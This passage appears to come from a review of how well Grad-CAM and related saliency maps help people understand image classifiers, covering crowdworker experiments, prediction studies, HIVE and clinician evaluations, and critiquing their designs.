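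In a second experiment, 43 workers saw a visualisation for one of two objects in a photograph and had to identify the object it was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. The maps therefore carried some information about the class and the quality of the network. But neither experiment tested plain Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM later failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked sharper, without learning anything about how it reached its answers.

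A more demanding test is whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this in experiments with 1,150 participants, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People studied a classifier's answers on example images, with or without maps, then predicted its answers on new images. Maps helped in some cases, including a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. On ImageNet photographs that the classifier tended to confuse, none of the methods tested, including Grad-CAM, improved people's predictions.

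A map can show that a classifier relies on the background by highlighting it. When a classifier confuses two similar animals, however, the maps for the two are likely to overlap, as Williamson and colleagues found, so they reveal little about how it chose.

People also find it hard to notice errors, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM, BagNets and two networks that compare images with learned examples, with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible answers, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

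### Studies with doctors

In some recent medical studies, doctors judge only whether the maps look right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a lung disease classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. They judged that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. In 9% of the maps, they saw signs that an artefact had influenced the highlighting.

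All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether a doctor would notice a wrong prediction. Draelos and Carin's experiment with online workers showed that a plausible map can be unfaithful.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured how accurately and quickly three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which on 912 images is a drop from about 30 errors to about one. Their reading time fell by about 25%.

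The order of the readings makes this result hard to interpret. The radiologists always saw the maps on their second reading, when they already knew the images, so familiarity alone could have made them faster and more accurate. A heat map for cancer also reveals that the network predicted cancer, and knowing this might have helped the radiologists even without the map. To separate these effects, a study would need some radiologists to read the images twice without help and others to see the network's prediction without the map.
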